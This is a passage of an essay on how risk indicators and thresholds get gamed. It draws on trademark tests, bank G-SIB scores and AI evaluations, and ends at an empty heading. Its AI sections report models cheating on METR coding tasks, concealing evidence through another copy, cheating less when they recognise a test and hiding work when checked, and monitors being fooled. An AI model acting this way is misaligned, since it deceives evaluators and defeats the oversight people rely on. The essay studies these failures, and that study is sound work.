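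Even a well-tested tool can produce mostly false alarms when the outcome it predicts is rare. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the people who will become violent and 30% of those who won't. If 100 patients in 1,000 become violent, the tool flags 70 of them and 270 others, so about one flag in five is right. If only 1 person in 1,000 becomes violent, about one flag in 430 is right, and anyone who acted on every flag would restrict hundreds of harmless people for each dangerous one.

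Dawes did consider decisions where nobody can measure the outcome. A university might want to predict which applicants will have fulfilling careers, but it would have to wait at least twenty years after they graduate to find out. He argued that equal weights are still reasonable if people know whether each item counts for or against the outcome. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can be fairly sure that, other things being equal, a model is more dangerous if it is better at fixing failed laboratory protocols. However, Dawes based this advice on tasks where researchers could check the answers, and nobody can check whether it also holds for tasks where the outcome can't be measured.

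His measure of success is also a poor fit for capability thresholds. When critics objected to his use of correlations, he replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, such as students or airport sites, so a good ranking is what matters. A capability threshold instead requires a yes-or-no decision about one model. Equal weights might correctly rank five models by danger without showing which, if any, have crossed the threshold.

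A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. Dawes considers this an unfair comparison, since people remember the formula's mistakes and forget their own. He is probably right about diagnoses, where the number of errors over thousands of patients is what matters. A developer worried about a single catastrophe has more reason to let people overrule a formula that is missing something obvious.

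### Trademark judges and their factors

In American trademark cases, the main question is usually whether consumers are likely to confuse the defendant's goods with the plaintiff's because their marks are similar. Each of the thirteen federal appeals circuits has its own list of six to thirteen factors for judges to consider. Nearly all the lists include the similarity of the marks, how closely related the goods are, evidence of actual confusion, the strength of the plaintiff's mark and the defendant's intent. Courts often say that their list is not exhaustive and that no single factor decides the case.

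Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, tested these claims on 331 opinions that federal trial courts issued between 2000 and 2004. He recorded how each judge ruled on every factor and on the overall question. Only six opinions explicitly used a factor outside the circuit's list. Judges in most circuits risk reversal if they skip a listed factor, and on average they skipped fewer than one in ten of the listed factors. Although the lists were formally open, they were almost closed in practice because appeal courts checked for the listed factors and judges gained little by adding others.

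For the main analysis, Beebe used the 192 opinions on preliminary injunctions (temporary orders before a full trial) and trials without a jury. Someone who knew only whether the judge found the marks similar could correctly classify 90% of the verdicts. Adding the relatedness of the goods raised this to 96%, and adding the other three common factors raised it to just 97%. A few combinations decided most of the cases:

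- In 71 opinions, the judge did not find that similarity favoured the plaintiff, and the plaintiff lost every time.
- In 65 of the others, the judge found that the defendant had meant to confuse consumers, and the plaintiff won every time.
- In 21 of the remaining 56, the judge found evidence of actual confusion, and the plaintiff won every time.

Beebe concludes that judges apply the test as a set of fixed rules, although in theory it is a balancing exercise. Kaplow expected standards to turn into rules as decisions accumulate, but in these cases the judges never announced the rules. Courts within the Second Circuit, which covers New York, found for the plaintiff whenever they found bad faith, even though the circuit had declared intent irrelevant, so a company that relied on the published law would have misjudged its chances.

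Relying on a few factors isn't necessarily a mistake. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, but the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have been right 80% of the time. Beebe regards the trademark judges' shortcuts as ingenious. But the bank study had a record of which firms failed, while Beebe had no independent measure of whether consumers were confused, so the 90% figure shows how predictable the judges were rather than how often they were right.

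### When the other factors fall into line

Judges still had to address the remaining factors, and Beebe found that those findings tended to "stampede" towards the verdict. He scored each opinion from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of factors that didn't favour confusion from the share that did. The average was 0.72 in the 102 opinions that found confusion likely, equivalent to about seven of eight factors favouring the plaintiff. It was −0.46 in the 90 opinions that found confusion unlikely, equivalent to about six of eight favouring the defendant. Every factor favoured the plaintiff in 34 of the 49 opinions where the judge found both bad intent and actual confusion.

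Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the factors overlap. If two products compete directly, their makers probably also advertise in the same places. But these were mostly disputes that the parties had failed to settle, so one would expect more mixed results. Beebe's explanation draws on experiments by the legal scholar Dan Simon and colleagues, which suggest that as people use evidence to reach a conclusion, the emerging conclusion also changes how they see the evidence, until nearly all of it seems to support that conclusion. This happens before they have decided, so judges may not be aware of it.

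Beebe also suggests two reasons the effect was stronger when plaintiffs won. Plaintiffs rarely sue unless at least a few factors favour them, so it is unlikely that every factor will favour the defendant. A judge who orders a company to stop using its name may also want more support for the decision than one who leaves things as they are.

His data can't show how the judges reasoned. The verdict may have shaped the finding on similarity, rather than the other way round. If so, the 90% figure partly measures the judges' habit of making their findings fit the verdict. Tushnet (2006), who heard him present the work, noted in *Barton Beebe and discussion on dilution* that the sample also covers only written opinions in legal databases.

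Plaintiffs won 37% of the time in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and 51% elsewhere. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, they won 64% of the time, compared with 43% elsewhere. Beebe suspects that the different lists are partly responsible, but differences in the cases could also explain the gap. He allows that New York may simply attract more foolhardy plaintiffs.

Later work broadly supports the finding that a few factors dominate, but differs on which ones. Lim's *Trademark Confusion Revealed* singles out actual confusion, the similarity of the marks and how directly the goods compete, whereas Beebe put more emphasis on intent. In *Trademark Confusion Simplified*, Lim (2023) argues that judges find such tests hard to apply consistently, and looks to experimental psychology and artificial intelligence for ways to reduce bias and variability.

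### Order, length and who does the scoring

The order of a list seems to have mattered less than its content. Beebe calls the courts' order largely haphazard, though similarity usually comes early. In the Fifth Circuit's standard list of seven factors, intent is sixth and actual confusion last, yet these two had an outsized influence across his sample. Order may still have had a smaller effect, since he didn't observe judges deciding the same case with the factors in a different order. He also cites research showing that order matters a great deal to people who stop once they have seen enough.

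Longer lists didn't lead judges to rely on more evidence. The tests in the sample averaged 7.5 factors, but two or three usually settled the verdict. Some factors were on the lists by accident. Courts in New York consider the quality of the defendant's goods because a defendant in a 1961 case argued that its high standards had protected the plaintiff's reputation, and courts have questioned ever since how quality bears on confusion. Such factors can make a verdict look better supported than it is. Similarly, a safety report in which ten indicators all point to "not crossed" is less reassuring if the same people scored most of them after forming a view.

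Scoring the items separately helps if it happens before the verdict and people then use the scores. The Hodgkin's doctors' codings contained information missing from their overall ratings. HCR-20 assessors also mark each item before giving a rating, but the same person does both, so an early impression can still affect the marks. Trademark judges publish their findings and verdict together, so readers can't tell which the judge reached first.

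One way round this is to have one group do the scoring and another do the weighing. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, which they said would stop an attacker more reliably. Civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries, and each side brought its own ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. Their main aims were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and not endanger bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three aims without saying which one the city should choose.

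The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. This led to a bullet that was better at stopping attackers than the one in use and less likely to cause serious injury than either that bullet or the one the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it. Dawes points out that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others had a rival that was at least as good on both stopping power and safety and better on at least one. Any set of weights would have led to one of those eight, so rating the bullets separately on each quality had resolved most of the dispute before anyone chose a weight.

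## How AI indicators are gamed

AI models are harder to assess than the bullets that the ballistics experts in Denver rated, which performed the same whatever the ratings were for. AI developers know which scores matter and can train for them, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975. Central banks had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and wanted to use these relationships to steer the economy. Goodhart observed that they tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

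A good indicator normally rises and falls with what people care about, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. Once the indicator has consequences, people look for the easiest way to move it, which may leave that ability unchanged. With AI, this can happen when the developer improves the score, the model distorts it during the test, or whoever wrote the threshold changes the definition. None of these requires bad faith. For example, a developer that publishes the best of several results may think it is simply choosing its best model.

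### Twenty-seven variants of one model

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

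Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average, just by chance. New votes after the release would gradually correct that error, but not the effect of the developer learning what voters like. If voters prefer long, flattering answers, the winning variant will tend to give them, and its high score will reflect a real preference but be weak evidence of how capable it is.

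Developers can also train on the questions that visitors ask. The study estimated that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers added leaderboard data to a model's training, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. An AI judge graded that test, so the gain with human voters might be smaller.

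LMArena replied that the study contained errors and questionable analysis. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, that submitting more than a rival wasn't unfair, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. LMArena did say it would change how it selects models for comparison. It had tightened its rules earlier that month, after Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked around 30th.

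Developers want high scores on leaderboards, but low scores are more convenient for them on tests for dangerous capabilities. Low scores are also easier to get, because a tester who draws out a model's abilities poorly will underestimate them, even unintentionally. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It believed the effect was probably small. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted low scores, but an outsider who saw only the scores couldn't have known whether a low one came from a weak model or a careless test.

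### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the model itself distorted the result when METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

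Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests for its final answer. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR had to decide how to score those runs. The last two columns below compare its estimates with two invented cut-offs, a 40-hour working week and a 160-hour working month.

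| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour cut-off | 160-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | not crossed | not crossed |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | crossed | not crossed |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | crossed | crossed |

A framework with either cut-off would have given a different verdict depending on how cheating was scored, which most readers would take for a technical detail. The effect is large because much of the cheating was on the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Under a rule like Anthropic's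 old one, which set the line at half the tasks, the model would reach the line by two of the three methods.

Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure understates what the model can do if it could have done the task honestly. When METR left these runs out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

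Under METR's usual rule, a model that cheats a lot gets a lower score than an equally able model that doesn't, and so looks less dangerous. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer or tester could change the score by rewriting a prompt.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put Sol below even the High threshold in that area.

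That was a reasonable solution, and a tester bound to a fixed cut-off couldn't have used it. But METR had set out to measure the model independently and ended up relying partly on scores from the company that made it.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Sol's cheating was easy to see. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is therefore an indicator that can also mislead. If a developer trains a model until the monitors stop finding anything, the model may have become honest or just better at hiding.

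There are signs that hiding is possible. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon raised a similar concern about a model that often recognised tests.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a more controlled experiment (discussed in Zvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*). Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, then gave it coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. When they told it that the exercise was a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often explained in its reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. The same message made little difference to the version without the extra training. When researchers told the trained version that they would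 check its work, it often tried to hide what it had done.

The experiment shows that a model can cheat in general yet show no sign of it on a test for cheating, so if a model could recognise such a test, a good result is weak evidence that it doesn't cheat. The researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models do.

So far, testers have mostly seen models trying to look more successful than they are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, these models routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which a model took extreme steps to gain long-term power. A model that deliberately did badly on a test would be harder to spot,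 because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one.

### Version 3.3 and the threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with a new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The table compares the policy's April wording with its July 2026 wording. The July version's changelog lists no changes to this threshold after May.

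| | April 2026 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | the model can "significantly help" them | the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
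| With what | creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | the whole process from design to deployment, which would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| Compared with what | not stated | for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Potential harm | "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said on its updates page that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". An argument for the new wording is that the old phrase, "significantly help", is vague. A model could arguably meet it by saving an expert team a few weeks, as other good software might. The new text names a bottleneck, describes the team and gives a baseline, so two assessors are more likely to be considering the same question.

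The new threshold is harder to reach than the April one because the model must be able to replace a leading specialist, but easier because the weapon can be far less destructive. A model that makes a competent team much faster at every step but can't replace the specialist could cross the April threshold if the weapon were destructive enough, but not the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the April one.

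The first difficult case came in June, with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the April text's "significantly help threat actors". Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, which also required harm far beyond COVID-19's, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a verdict under the old wording.

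The revision came about two weeks before the verdict, but the timing doesn't establish a motive. Work on a much stronger model can naturally expose flaws in a definition. That is also when a company has the most to lose from the old definition, so outsiders need more than the company's own explanation.

Zvi thinks the loss of the scarce specialist is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about looking only at that path, because a team might use a model to get past several smaller obstacles and never need the specialist. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants them to require much stronger grounds, "especially in response to a pending event", and to tolerate some real drawbacks from rules they have come to dislike. He now expects leading developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous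 model as if it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's safeguards fit the second half of that prediction. Anthropic explains in a post on its biology safeguards that it launched Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. In September, Anthropic again judged a new model, Mythos 5.1, to be below the revised threshold, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for its general-release version. The change of wording seems to have had little effect on what the public could do with these models. It mainly hurt outsiders, who can't compare a verdict from April with one from June.

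A developer could largely fix this by applying both definitions to the next model and publishing both verdicts, much as statisticians publish an old and a new series side by side. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require that. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must record the differences and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewer doesn't assess the substance of its decisions. A change like the one in May, or the July change to the research-automation threshold, could pass that review whether or not it was wise.

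### Whether an open list is harder to game

The main reason to expect open, unweighted lists to resist gaming is that a developer can train a model to score well on a known test, but can't train it for evidence that nobody has yet thought of collecting. The model also can't easily adjust its behaviour to a test if it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

Anthropic's Risk Report describes eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Zvi also argues that if Anthropic has prepared for exactly those eight, ruling them out shows little about a ninth. The list would be informative only if it worked like a "held out test set", which is a set of examples kept out of training so that they give a fair test later. An open list can include such examples because someone can add an item after the developer has finished preparing.

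However, an open list lets an assessor choose among many pieces of evidence, much as private testing let Meta choose among 27 variants. Suppose a model is over the threshold, and a developer has ten independent indicators, each with a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that it isn't. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them will be reassuring. With no stated weights, the developer can present that one as the most relevant and explain, perhaps truthfully, that the others are saturated, unrealistic or preliminary.

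An open list offers some protection against a developer that trains for the test and a model that recognises the test, but very little against an assessor who prefers one verdict, particularly if the assessor works for the developer. Trademark judges had no such stake in their cases, yet most of the factors they assessed still supported their verdicts.

The size of the effect in AI is unknown. Banks report to a published formula, and researchers have measured how they respond to it. Nobody can do the same for holistic judgement about AI models, because developers state no weighting to compare the decision with. A developer could keep its list open and still reduce the problem by writing down, before the results arrive, which results would count as bad news. It could add evidence later, but readers would see what it had originally expected to matter.

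### METR's questions about GPT-5

An outside tester sees a model's answers but not how the developer trained it. To fill that gap, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. The questions covered facts that could make a test misleading, including:

- whether training might have taught the model to underperform on tests like METR's
- whether its design or training made its written reasoning a poorer guide to how it reached an answer
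- whether OpenAI knew of better ways to draw out its abilities, or had seen results out of line with METR's

The answers help a tester interpret a low score. If the developer trained the model to avoid the subject, a low score shows little about what someone could get out of the model by undoing that training. If the developer confirms that it did no such training, the model is more likely to lack the ability. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review and the checklist support each other, since reading a model's reasoning is useful only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise it.

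The checklist depends on the developer being both honest and well informed, and Anthropic's experience suggests that being well informed is harder than it sounds. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because it might learn to write what graders like. In the August Risk Report, in a passage that Zvi quotes, Anthropic disclosed that its training process had accidentally rewarded or punished reasoning in 5.1% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the sources of the problem, and then found more. If a tester had asked before it found them, Anthropic could have given a sincere but wrong answer.

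METR has since asked for more than questionnaire answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its responses to a longer questionnaire and gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model without some of its usual restrictions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR said this approval changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

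As part of a wider study of four companies, METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR, the researcher, acting as a misaligned model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack, as they can with a model that has to reason in writing. A written answer from Anthropic about how well its monitors worked would probably not have revealed the weakness or why current models would find it hard to exploit.

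## How banks respond to a published score of systemic importance

Bank regulators use a published formula to decide which banks would do the most damage to the world economy if they failed. Every November, the Financial Stability Board names these "global systemically important banks" (G-SIBs), and each of them has to hold extra capital. The formula has an exhaustive list of indicators, a stated weight for each and a fixed cut-off. Few AI frameworks have any of these. Banks can work out how a change in their business would affect their score, and researchers can check the banks' figures to see whether they make such changes in response.

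### Thirteen indicators and one total

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, designed the formula. It measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the committee's rulebook, divides thirteen indicators into five categories, each worth 20% of the total.

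| Category | Indicators, with their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Size | total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to them (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | claims on other financial firms (6.67%), liabilities to them (6.67%), securities the bank has issued (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | assets held for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
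| Complexity | over-the-counter derivatives (6.67%), assets that are hard to value (6.67%), securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) |

A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to the nearest whole number.

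The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found in 2013 that this category had a larger effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets. A bank that would score 900 in the category now gets 500, which adds 100 points to its total instead of 180. But a bank already above the cap can expand its payments business without raising its score. The Committee has said it wants to find a replacement for the cap.

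Banks that score at least 130 are global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The Basel Committee sorts them into "buckets" 100 points wide, and banks in higher buckets must have more capital, which they raise from shareholders or retain from profits. The Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the score range for each bucket and the data behind the scores. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) lists the banks in each bucket as of November 2026.

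| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty, to discourage the largest banks from growing further. If a bank enters that bucket, the Committee adds a higher one. The EU's Code of Practice for AI similarly requires each company to define at least one risk tier that its model hasn't reached.

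The Committee publishes the cut-offs, the sample totals and every bank's figures so that banks can see how their actions affect their scores. It wants banks to respond, since a bank that permanently sells part of its derivatives business becomes less dangerous to everyone else. But the same information also helps a bank lower its score without changing its business.

### What a 5% cut is worth

Suppose a bank has category scores of 160 for size, 289 for cross-border activity, 195 for interconnectedness, 206 for substitutability and 305 for complexity. Its overall score is the average of these, 231, which is just inside the second bucket.

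Its complexity score comes from three figures, which can be compared with the real sample totals for the end of 2024:

- €36 trillion of over-the-counter derivatives, out of €715.9 trillion, scores 503
- €15 billion of hard-to-value assets, out of €756 billion, scores 198
- €95 billion of securities for trading or sale, out of €4,445 billion, scores 214

The derivatives figure is the notional amount, which is used to calculate the payments on a contract. It is far larger than what the parties owe each other, and a bank can lower it quickly by letting short-term contracts expire or by postponing new ones.

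The bank can reduce its derivatives by 5% in late December, to €34.2 trillion, and rebuild them in January. The reduction lowers its score on that indicator to 479, its complexity score to 297 and its overall score to 229.4, which rounds to 229. This moves the bank into the first bucket and cuts its extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 1%. With €600 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets counted more heavily the riskier they are), it needs €3 billion less capital. If capital from shareholders costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, it saves €150 million a year.

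The same cut would not help a bank with a score of 280, which would have to lose 51 points to move to a lower bucket. The incentive is therefore strongest near the edge of a bucket. The cut would also achieve nothing if every bank in the sample made it, because scores depend on each bank's share of the total. When only some banks make the cut, the others' shares rise. The Basel Committee (2024) has pointed out that one bank's window dressing (making its figures look better for a reporting date) can raise another's score.

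A lower score also takes effect sooner than a higher one. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket in 2026 and has until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). According to Portfolio, a bank that moves down can normally use the lower requirement at once, although its national authority may delay this.

### When supervisors can overrule the score

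Supervisors first calculate every score and assign the buckets by formula. They can then propose changes for individual banks, using extra indicators from a separate list or facts that are hard to express as a number, such as a major restructuring. The Financial Stability Board and national authorities make the final decision after consulting the Basel Committee.

The Basel Committee sets strict conditions for this:

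- Supervisors may override the formula only in exceptional cases, which the Committee expects to be rare.
- They must consider the damage a failure would do, and may not consider how likely it is.
- They may not give a bank credit because its country has good plans for handling failures.
- They must document their evidence, and other people must be able to verify it.
- The change must have a material effect on the bank, such as a different capital requirement.

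A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose lowering the bank's requirement than to propose raising it, while authorities in other countries need a stronger justification to propose raising it. The Committee's stated reason is that it sets minimum standards, but the rule also makes it harder for a country to favour its own banks or burden a foreign competitor.

The Basel Committee acknowledges that a bank can be in a bucket that doesn't match its score. It doesn't appear to publish how often judgement has caused this, but outsiders can look for such cases by comparing each bank's published score with its bucket.

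Supervisors could also use judgement to catch the hypothetical bank. Its home supervisor could show that the derivatives came back in January and propose keeping the bank in the second bucket. But if many banks did the same thing every year, supervisors would have to use an exceptional power routinely.

### Evidence of window dressing

Central bank researchers Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that, as Goodhart's law would suggest, systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The effect was stronger at banks that had more to gain from lower indicators and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. This difference between banks is more informative than the average fall, because a general holiday slowdown wouldn't obviously have a larger effect on the banks with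 the most to gain.

*Is window dressing by banks systemically important* describes work by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik on G-SIBs that temporarily shrink their balance sheets at year-end. Their 2021 study covered banks in the European Union. According to its abstract, reproduced by Mondo Visione, the reductions were large enough for banks to lower their capital surcharges or avoid being named as G-SIBs. The Basel Committee wants to stop such temporary reductions around reporting dates, which BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024) describes as "regulatory arbitrage behaviour".

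Banks with stronger capital ratios or higher national surcharges did less window dressing. A national surcharge can make the G-SIB score less important. If a regulator requires 2% of extra capital for domestic reasons and the bank only has to meet the higher of the two requirements, cutting the G-SIB surcharge from 1.5% to 1% doesn't reduce the capital the bank must hold.

These studies left some doubt about whether the G-SIB rules or something else caused the falls. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) addressed this with unusually extensive data on individual banks and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period when only one is exposed to the suspected cause. Suppose derivatives fall by 8% in December at banks that would benefit from a lower score, and by 4% at banks that wouldn't. The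 researcher attributes the extra 4 percentage points to the rules, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

*Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a shorter account of the study, attributes about half of the year-end fall in over-the-counter derivatives to the G-SIB rules. That half is roughly 3% to 5% of global activity each year, which would be €21 trillion to €36 trillion of the €716 trillion that the sample reported for the end of 2024. Not every bank has a reason to take part, so the banks that do take part must cut by more than 3% to 5% on average. The invented bank's 5% cut is therefore quite modest.

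### Other reasons for a year-end fall

If the rules explain about half of the fall in derivatives, other year-end effects may explain the rest. Most banks' financial years end at the same time, when many of their customers are also closing their books and trading less. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* notes that companies outside banking may window-dress too, to impress or reassure investors. A rebound in the first quarter shows that a fall was temporary but not what caused it, because ordinary business also picks up in January.

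The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic window dressing by the American G-SIBs. It suggests that other economic forces may affect both these banks and their smaller competitors. The Forum's members are the American G-SIBs, and "incontrovertible" is a much higher standard than research normally has to meet. Three other industry bodies, in a reply summarised by the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), also refer only to "perceived" window dressing.

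Naylor and colleagues compare G-SIBs with other banks, so forces that affect both groups equally can't explain their result. The result would be less reliable if G-SIBs' customers slow down more in December than other banks' customers do, which is plausible because the largest banks serve more hedge funds and multinational companies. Still, customers alone can't easily explain Behn and colleagues' finding that the banks with most to gain cut the most. The existence of the effect is better established than its exact size. Pliszka and Schlam, in the Bundesbank analysis *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior*, call their results "indicative" of window dressing, which seems a fair description of the evidence as a whole.

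### Averages over the year

In March 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report most of the indicators as averages over the year instead of year-end values. The change would affect amounts measured at a point in time, such as outstanding derivatives. Payments already accumulate over the whole year, so a bank can't lower them much in the last week of December.

According to Retail Banker International, the Committee asked for views on averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily values, and preferred daily values. The table shows how each option would affect the invented bank if it cut its derivatives by 5% for the last ten of 250 working days.

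| Value reported | Average cut | Score before rounding | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end | 5% | 229.4 | first |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 1.25% | 230.6 | second |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 0.42% | 230.9 | second |
| Average of 250 days | 0.2% | 230.9 | second |

Even an average of quarter-end values would make this particular cut useless, but the bank could still reach the first bucket by making the same cut at the end of every quarter. With daily averages, it would have to keep its derivatives lower for most of the year, which is much closer to what the regulators want.

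Averaging deals only with the timing of a cut. Banks can also reduce notional amounts by cancelling contracts that offset each other. This lowers the indicator all year but may leave their actual exposure almost unchanged.

More frequent reporting also costs money, and the consultation included options for applying the change to fewer banks. The Risk.net article *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* describes another expected side effect. Markets for short-term loans secured on securities could become calmer at year-end, but banks might have less room on their balance sheets for such lending.

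On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing and a new consultation on the whole scoring method. Banks with exposures above €200 billion currently have to publish their indicators even if the Committee doesn't score them. Raising the threshold to €350 billion would spare 24 of these unscored banks, or 60%, from this requirement, according to Walker (2026, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*).

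The Committee's standards take effect in a country only when it puts them into its own rules. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American G-SIBs. It proposed a new method in March 2026 (Mondaq, *Capital Recalibration*, 2026) and was preparing to finalise it on 1 December (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

### Lessons for AI thresholds

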